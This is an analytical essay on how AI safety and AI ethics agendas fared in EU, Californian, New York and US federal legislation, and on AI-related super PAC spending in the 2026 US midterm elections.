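California's law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A hiring program that wrongly rejects 100,000 applicants never causes such an incident, however much harm it does in total. The definition therefore leaves out most present harms, even if the drafters didn't want to exclude them.

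### Amending a bill or starting a new one

Advocates can try to add a clause to a bill that is already moving through the legislature, or find a legislator to introduce a new bill. A moving bill already has supporters and a deadline, but the clause's survival depends on negotiators who may not care about it. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, describes a current case. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate added a requirement for independent testing of the most capable models to a large economic development bill. The House had passed its version without it, by 148 votes to 2. Six negotiators have been trying to reconcile the two texts since 30 July, and the bill lapses if both chambers have not agreed by 5 January 2027. One of the six sponsored the AI clause, but three come from the House.

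Advocates can draft the text of a new bill themselves. In California a bill's "sponsor" is often an outside organisation that supplies the idea and gathers support, while the legislator who introduces the bill is its "author". Sponsors have this control over the text, but they must build a majority from nothing, and opponents can concentrate on a single bill.

### How general-purpose models entered the EU AI Act

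The European Commission built its 2021 proposal around uses of AI, sorting them into unacceptable, high and limited risk. A company that sold software for ranking job applicants would have had many duties, but the developer of a model able to rank applicants, write code and give chemistry advice would have had none until someone put the model to a listed use.

The Future of Life Institute told the Commission in August 2021 that the law should cover general-purpose systems directly. It argued that the original developer should carry part of the burden, because a small firm that builds on someone else's model cannot examine or repair it. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the national governments' negotiations, proposed instead that such systems should not fall under the Act merely for being general-purpose. France, the next chair, reversed this in May 2022. That December the governments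 agreed to extend some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems, though a developer could avoid these duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions.

They adopted that position less than a week after ChatGPT's release, so they had accepted the principle before the public alarm of 2023. This makes it more likely that advocates had some influence, but the Institute was one of several voices, and nobody has shown that its submission changed the text. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 with separate duties for "foundation models".

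Ethics advocates also wanted the Act to cover general-purpose models. In April 2023 Timnit Gebru, Alex Hanna and researchers from the AI Now Institute and Mozilla published a brief against excluding these models, and more than 50 experts and organisations signed it. They argued that many harms, such as bias learned from training data, start with the original developer, and that developers should not be able to pass on responsibility with a disclaimer.

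Companies and some national governments resisted strict rules. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from firms including Siemens and Renault, warned that Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding duties on foundation models. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, and a former French digital minister was advising Mistral. The Future of Life Institute campaigned against the three governments' proposal.

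Negotiators settled on two tiers of rules in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The stricter tier is for models with "systemic risk".

### Duties for models with systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can contest this, and the Commission can add models below the line or move it. Developers in this tier must:

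- evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model against theft and tampering

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork, but not from the systemic-risk duties.

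The EU AI Act defines systemic risk to cover serious effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no casualty figure like California's. Its preamble mentions weapons, loss of control and models that copy themselves, but also harmful bias and discrimination, so advocates focused on catastrophic risk and those focused on discrimination could both find their concerns in the law.

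Discrimination became a lower priority when experts turned these broad terms into a code of practice. The code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it have a simple way to show that they comply with the Act. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the safety chapter. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first draft, from November 2024, also included large-scale discrimination on its main list. The drafters took it off that list in March 2025 despite objections from civil society groups, leaving developers to consider it in a general search for other risks.

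The legal argument for this change was that the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, while much simpler software also produces discriminatory results. But the change still made it compulsory for companies to address catastrophic risks and left it largely to their judgement whether to address discrimination, a present harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

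### The delays of 2026

The Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing them as part of a package of amendments to EU digital laws, intended to save businesses €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament and national governments approved the AI part in June 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that most of the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, but the Commission can still enforce the general-purpose rules from 2 August 2026. The Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

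The main duties concerning catastrophic risk thus became enforceable 16 months before most of the duties on biased hiring and lending. Some other rules on present harms were not delayed, and some were added or tightened. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and Mills adds that transparency rules for AI-generated content also kept their original date. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) announced a new ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* also lists tighter limits on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

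The pressure for delay came from business and from worries about competitiveness, with no sign that safety advocates asked for it. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) thought the high-risk rules too demanding and complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels had "only bought (itself) more time". The two sets of rules also had very different opponents. The high-risk rules affect many European firms, whereas the systemic-risk rules affect a few developers, mostly American, most of which had already signed the code. This difference probably did more to keep the general-purpose rules on schedule than any judgment about which dangers were greater.

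### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California. Its sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable a critical harm, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as weapons or cyberattacks. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused such harm.

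OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investors Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, a former speaker of the US House of Representatives. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it. Wiener softened it in August, partly at Anthropic's request, so that the attorney general could seek damages only after harm had occurred or become imminent. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it regulated only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data, which are typical concerns of ethics advocates.

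Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency and outside checks on what companies disclose. Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, along these lines. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that summer, both SB 53 and its New York counterpart left out SB 1047's liability provisions. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

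The law, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must not punish staff who raise safety concerns. The law counts 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage as catastrophic only if they result from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

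SB 53 omits SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" clause. A company breaks SB 53 if it ignores its own framework, but the law sets no level of danger at which the company must withhold a model, so one with a lax framework could legally release a risky model. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than lawmakers can write detailed rules. Transparency also gives later lawmakers a record of what companies promised and how often things went wrong, which SB 1047's drafters did not have.

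SB 53 doesn't address bias, surveillance or lost work, but California has dealt with some of these in other laws. In the same month as the veto, Newsom signed one law that makes developers disclose information about their training data and another that requires hidden marks in AI-generated images. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, he approved safety rules for companion chatbots but vetoed a bill that would have required human review when employers use software to discipline or dismiss workers. Advocates for workers lost to business groups that feared the cost, and nothing suggests that SB 53 reduced support for the workers' bill.

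### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which state assembly member Alex Bores helped write. The version it passed banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which would have made New York's law stricter than California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that the legislature amend it to match SB 53 closely. The amended law dropped the ban but still differs from SB 53 in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. The law takes effect in January 2027.

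| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest harm that counts | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | 100 dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion | As in SB 53 |
| Rule for a dangerous model | Do not release it | Follow the company's own framework | Do not release it | As in SB 53 |
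| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computing, 30% for repeats | $1 million | $10 million, $30 million for repeats | $1 million, $3 million for repeats |

In both states, the bill's sponsors gave up the power to stop a release in order to get a law passed. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier law, which suggests that disclosure is a much easier demand to win. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

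### Why federal bills stalled

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill of autumn 2025 was far stricter than anything the states had passed. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill also covers civil liberties and jobs, so it addresses concerns of both groups of advocates. A year later it had no date for a vote.

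Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Congress had not yet passed a budget, and Republican senator Rick Scott asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Democrat Mark Warner said Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment". Even company chiefs who were asking for regulation that week could not get a date for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*.

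The hardest dispute was over preemption, a national law's power to cancel or block state laws. Technology companies want one set of rules for the whole country. In 2025 the Senate had voted against blocking state AI laws, so the industry's allies in Congress needed something to offer in return for preemption, and federal rules on catastrophic risk were an obvious thing to offer.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made such an offer in June 2026 with a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required the largest developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, much as California does. In exchange, states would have lost some of their powers over AI for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden California's law on training data and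 part of its law on marking AI-generated content. The draft would thus have traded these protections against present harms for federal rules on catastrophe.

Safety advocates had the most to gain from this exchange, but prominent ones refused it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but objected that existing state laws protected children and consumers much better than the draft would, according to a report ArcaMax carried. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption. On the right, Representative Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported.

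### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of their draft as the FRONTIER Act, but with the earlier trade-off reversed. The bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. States would have kept their laws on business use of AI, protection of minors and general consumer protection. One group backing the bill credited public feedback with narrowing the preemption, according to Capitol Releases.

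The bill borrowed California's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion, and it sorted companies into three tiers:

| Tier | Who belongs | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | A published framework and a yearly independent audit |
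| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

Roughly five companies would have been in the top tier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. They could therefore exempt companies from the rules as training grew more expensive, but could not extend the rules to a developer that had made a dangerous model cheaply.

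The bill would have let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. But no federal official could have restricted a model on those grounds in any other way, which would probably have made it harder for the government to repeat that June's forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, had a similar problem. According to Bot Mutiny's summary in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. California uses those figures to determine which risks a company must plan for, while Anthropic's draft used them to limit what the government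 may do. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already is. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

### Three bills in December 2026

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major frontier bills. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

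| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan, Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding limits | No federal safety standards | No release without approval | Government safety standards, and limits on how fast abilities may grow |

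The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the first of these proposals to deal directly with AI that builds better AI. Officials could require "meaningful human oversight" of development, which would in effect let them forbid fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. Most of the measures would take effect 18 months after passage, a long delay for people who expect automated research by 2028. Hashim and colleagues call the draft the strongest of the three. They write for Transformer, whose main funder also funds much AI safety work. A company facing limits on its growth would describe the draft differently.

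None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). During the alarm of September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other safety and consumer groups had sent the Senate a joint letter. They urged it to leave state powers alone, require independent audits and let the government, not companies, set binding standards. The revised FRONTIER Act does not meet the last of these requests. The letter was one influence among many, since governors and conservatives such as Roy also defended state laws.

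Dropping preemption removed the main benefit a federal law offered the industry, and it lost the FRONTIER Act its chief Republican supporter. Trahan says that talks with Obernolte continue, but he has not formally joined the revised bill. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill, which would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, is more drastic than the other three and offers companies even less. All these proposals lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then have more control over the agenda, but President Trump, who still opposes strict rules, can veto any bill that passes.

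### What the texts contain for each agenda

| Text | Catastrophic risk | Present harms | Delay or trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force since 2024 | Duties for models with systemic risk, enforceable since August 2026 | Bans on some uses; duties for hiring, credit and policing | Most high-risk duties delayed to December 2027; discrimination dropped from the code's compulsory list |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published frameworks and incident reports | None; separate state laws cover some | No trade found |
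| New York's RAISE Act, effective January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | None | No trade found |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Federal frameworks and incident reports | Would have overridden some state protections | Present harms traded for catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Audits, verifiers and emergency orders | Would have left most state protections in place | State laws on catastrophic risk traded for a federal one |
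| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI, December 2026 | Evaluations and power to block models | Little of their own; stronger state laws stay | None |

Congress has so far done more about present harms than about catastrophe. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make them, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). These bills addressed narrow harms with identifiable victims, and they did not require Congress to decide how dangerous AI might become. Bills on bias have fared worse. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which deals with discrimination by algorithms, had not advanced beyond its introduction.

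## Election spending by AI safety groups

The members of Congress elected in November 2026 will decide whether to revive the frontier AI bills. Technology investors, AI safety advocates and unions all tried to influence who was elected, mainly through super PACs. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, so they buy their own television adverts, leaflets and text messages.

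Election spending can help elect an ally, but each House member is one of 435, so donors may care more about how the spending affects other politicians. Politicians may decide not to sponsor an AI bill if they see a colleague lose after sponsoring one, or decide it is safe if they see donors defend that colleague. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said such spending is "partly about sending a signal to other politicians" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

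The cryptocurrency industry had already tried using election spending to threaten politicians. Its super PAC, Fairshake, claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024. Such a threat works only while politicians believe it, so super PACs have a reason to look unbeatable. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), they usually do this by spreading small sums across races that the candidate they support will almost certainly win. In 2026 Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A super PAC's overall win rate is therefore weak evidence of what its spending achieved.

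### The rival networks

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the political network Leading the Future in August 2025 with $100 million, Fortune (2025) reported. They modelled it on Fairshake, according to technology writer Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network advocates light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. One arm, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans.

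Public First has the same two-party design but wants binding rules for frontier developers. Its central nonprofit, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Its super PACs include Jobs and Democracy, for Democrats, and Defending Our Values, for Republicans. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Some of the company's researchers also contributed. Two other super PACs often took Public First's side: You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, and Dream NYC, whose donors work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

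The two networks are not simply for and against regulation. In a CNBC article, Leading the Future co-founder Josh Vlasto denied that the network opposes state laws and pointed to its support for New York's RAISE Act. Yet the network spent about $8 million to defeat one of the act's authors.

Gage classes two more groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, as "AI populists". They worry more about who controls AI than about the technology itself, and they spend against candidates the industry supports. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI company employees and from unions of teachers and professors. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Neither group puts catastrophic risk first, although campaign-finance trackers often count their spending as "pro-safety".

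### The New York primary

Alex Bores, the state assembly member who helped write the RAISE Act, entered the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress in October 2025. The district is heavily Democratic, so the primary would probably decide who represented it. Leading the Future made Bores its main target. An early advert from the group attacked laws like his as a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

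Sledge found that the two main networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, more than 40% of their spending on primaries. Rogelberg gives a higher total of $27 million, with $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him, because she includes allied groups such as Larsen's.

Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who took 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had backed him with $10 million. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, so the industry had beaten one author of the law, but another supporter of the law won. On election night he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them.

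Safety advocates said the attacks had backfired. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash took him "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) had made much the same argument the day before the vote. The attacks did make Bores better known, but it is unclear how much of his rise in the polls they caused, because his supporters also spent millions of dollars praising him and little-known candidates often gain support once a campaign gets going.

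Both sides then argued about what other politicians should learn from the race. In his concession speech, Bores said the "AI oligarchs" had wanted to frighten people and had found "just how ready people are to push back", WYSU (2026) reported. Brad Carson of Public First said he would welcome another such fight because it had drawn attention to AI safety. Kovacevich replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed", according to the same article, which Encode AI reposted.

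A legislator could reasonably draw either lesson. Writing an AI law had brought Bores $8 million of attacks, but also far more money than an assembly member could normally expect. At least some politicians were evidently not afraid of the industry's money. On the same day in Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the state Senate after openly criticising AI super PACs.

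The networks became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

### How much each side spent

Published totals for 2026 range from about $72 million to $250 million because they count different things:

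| Total | What it covers | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Spending for or against federal candidates by AI-focused super PACs, in filings up to 6 November | Transformer's tracker, cited by Gage |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | White's Tech Influence Watch, cited by Stan |
| About $185 million | Money that AI companies and investors had put into the networks, spent or not | An early tally by AI Vote Guide |
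| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |

The first two totals are close, and they probably differ because their sources count different groups as AI groups. The third comes from *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a forum post from early in the campaign, when Public First's super PACs had spent only $3.48 million.

The groups say they have raised far more than their filings show. Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), while Citation Needed found $75.1 million in filings. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors and may account for some of the difference. Public First Action said by the end of June that it had raised over $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group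 Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Nonprofits can also spend money on public education, which is not included in counts of spending on candidates.

The filings still show that safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million of the $72.3 million, while Leading the Future's side spent $27.9 million. This contradicts the common picture of a rich industry outspending a few worried campaigners. The industry kept its advantage in lobbying. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025 alone, Michigan Public reported.

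The AI super PACs spent most of their money before the autumn. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Tech Influence Watch had counted $55.5 million in spending on federal races by mid-August. That leaves about $24 million for the last eleven weeks, when voters were choosing between the parties. These totals exclude state races, where both sides were active.

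### Results by network

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November and gained more than 40 House seats. The table shows the results Gage lists for each network. It omits Leading the Future's many safe seats.

| Network | Its side won | Its side lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | For Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | For Darline Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout (Republicans) |
| Public First | For Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener (Democrats) and Pete Ricketts (Republican) | For Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer (Republicans) |
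| Guardrails Alliance | Against Jon Husted, Flint, Jay Feely and Buckhout (Republicans) and Jimmy Gomez (Democrat) | None |
| Tomorrow Together | Against Husted, Roger Marshall, Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden and Rob Bresnahan (Republicans) | None |

Leading the Future spent the most on Graham, a senator from South Carolina. Estimates of that spending range from $3.2 million in Transformer's tracker to $4.8 million in Stan's report. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". In North Carolina, Leading the Future and Guardrails Alliance spent on opposite sides of the same race. Leading the Future spent $509,000 on Buckhout's primary, and Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

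Public First's most significant winner is Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and will have more experience writing frontier AI law than almost any other member of Congress. Its support for Republicans mostly failed. In Florida's 25th district, Moskowitz, backed by the industry group Leading the Future, defeated Singer, whom Public First had backed. The two populist groups' record of "11 for 11" counts Husted twice because both opposed him, so together they opposed ten losing candidates.

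The industry's candidates did badly, and Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but party explains nearly all of them. Predicting from party alone that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 19 of the 21 different candidates in the table above. The exceptions are Ricketts, a Republican who held his Senate seat in Nebraska, and Gomez, a Democrat who lost in California. Gomez's defeat is the best evidence of the populists' influence because a national swing to the Democrats does not explain it, but it is only one race.

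Large sums also failed in races where AI was not the donors' cause. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's pick in Texas lost, and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. Public First also often spent its money long before November. It spent $960,000 to help Marques in his Alabama primary, which he won, so his later defeat by a Democrat is weak evidence of whether that money worked.

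The result leaves safety advocates with few new Republican allies. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a frontier AI law will almost certainly need support from both parties. Public First backed both parties to prepare for this, but the Republican half of its plan failed.

### Data centres on the ballot

Voters directed most of their anger about AI at data centres. They voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, across ten states. Fortune gives the average margin as 49 percentage points. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter and that Perry, Ohio, restricted data centre operators that seek tax breaks.

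These votes are much clearer evidence of public opinion than the candidates' races because each was about a single subject, data centres. But the issues were land, water, electricity bills and tax breaks. People can oppose a data centre next door without thinking that AI will escape human control, and those who do fear this may not mind where the computers are.

Democrats and their allies noticed the anger and spent $140 million on adverts against data centres, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). That was more than three times what the safety and populist super PACs spent on candidates. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, counted a different set of adverts. It found adverts on "tech accountability" in 136 federal and governors' races and put their cost at about $60 million. The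 most common theme linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington.

Newsweek also reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were "boosters" on its scorecard of views on AI. It does not give the share of boosters among the surviving Republicans. If that share was also 13 in 15, boosters were no more likely to lose than other House Republicans.

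Polls differ on how much AI mattered to voters. In Blue Rose Research findings that Rogelberg cited in June, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues, though its importance had risen faster than any other issue's. In NBC's exit poll in November, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. AI had become more prominent by then, but NBC also asked about AI and data centres together, so the poll doesn't show how many of those voters were thinking about catastrophic risk.

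The super PACs' own adverts don't help answer this either, because they often avoided the subject. Texas Tribune (2026) described one in which American Mission promoted a congressional candidate as a "MAGA warrior" and did not mention AI explicitly. Fortune (2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency groups in Illinois similarly promised to fight Trump and only occasionally alluded to their industries. A candidate's win on such adverts may gain the donors a friendly vote, but it isn't evidence that the public supports their policy.

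### What a fair test would need

Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, called the AI groups' spending "a real experiment" in whether money can sway races the way companies want. But the spending had no comparison group, and super PACs choose their races and prefer candidates who are already likely to win. To measure the spending's effect, a researcher would first have to exclude the safe seats, then compare the remaining candidates with similar ones who received no AI money that year.

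Forecasts made before the adverts ran would give a baseline. Suppose forecasters had given each of Public First's nine candidates a chance of winning, and those chances added up to five. Its five wins would then match what it could have expected without spending anything. Researchers would learn more from vote margins than from wins, since a few hundred thousand dollars might move a margin by one point without changing who wins.

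Primaries offer a cleaner comparison because all the candidates belong to one party. A network could go further and randomly choose which towns see an advert about AI risk, then survey voters in all the towns about the candidate and the issue. That would also show whether such an advert works better than one about electricity bills.

None of this would measure the signal to other politicians. To measure it, a researcher could follow state legislators who were considering AI bills in 2025 and check whether those with the most reason to expect attacks were less likely to introduce one in 2027. Members of the new Congress will provide a further test when they decide whether to sponsor a frontier AI bill.

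### A leading AI company as the safety side's donor

Anthropic builds frontier models and pays for a campaign to regulate them. Conservative critics say it is shaping the rules in its own interest, and White told NPR that the fight between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Compulsory testing would cost less for a company that already tests its models thoroughly than for a rival that tests less. Limits on chip exports, which Anthropic also supports, would slow its Chinese competitors.

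Anthropic (2026) answered the charge when it announced its first gift. It said effective rules mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency duties should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, which would spare small firms. In July, Anthropic (2026) added that governments should be able to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Such rules could cost Anthropic a great deal. But the draft bill that leaked from the company in October would have given the government a much narrower power to block a model, so Anthropic's general statements don't settle whether the charge is true.

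Accounts also differ on what the $40 million paid for. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the first gift as support for candidates. Anthropic said in July that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election and that both were for public education and policy work. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because money for education lets a nonprofit use its other donations for politics. If Public First Action's own fundraising figure is right, Anthropic supplied at most about two-fifths of the group's income. The public cannot check who gave most of the rest.

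Anthropic's involvement may also have prompted the industry to spend money on the contest. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws, and doubts that the spending would have happened otherwise. Safety advocates disagree about how closely to work with the company. Accepting its help gives them a donor that can match the industry's spending, but it also lets opponents describe every safety candidate as Anthropic's.

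AI ethics groups had no such donor and, by Gage's account, spent nothing on candidates. Many are charities, which US tax law bars from taking part in election campaigns. Candidates still brought AI's present harms to voters because they found the issues useful. Tech Oversight saw adverts about the use of AI in decisions to deny health cover, about protecting children, and about data centres. Guardrails Alliance, which had union donors, came closest to being a super PAC for people who put present harms first, but it aimed to punish candidates for taking the industry's money rather than to elect candidates who planned to address biased software.

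## Choice of arguments and allies

Every campaign on catastrophic AI risk has to decide how openly to talk about it. Super PAC adverts in 2026 often avoided AI altogether, presumably because their makers expected other subjects to win more votes. Advocates have mostly argued that AI could cause human extinction, that it threatens national security, or that it already harms people by taking their jobs or endangering their children. They also have to choose allies, and the argument affects who is willing to join. Parents' groups will join a campaign about children's safety but may stay away from one about bioweapons.

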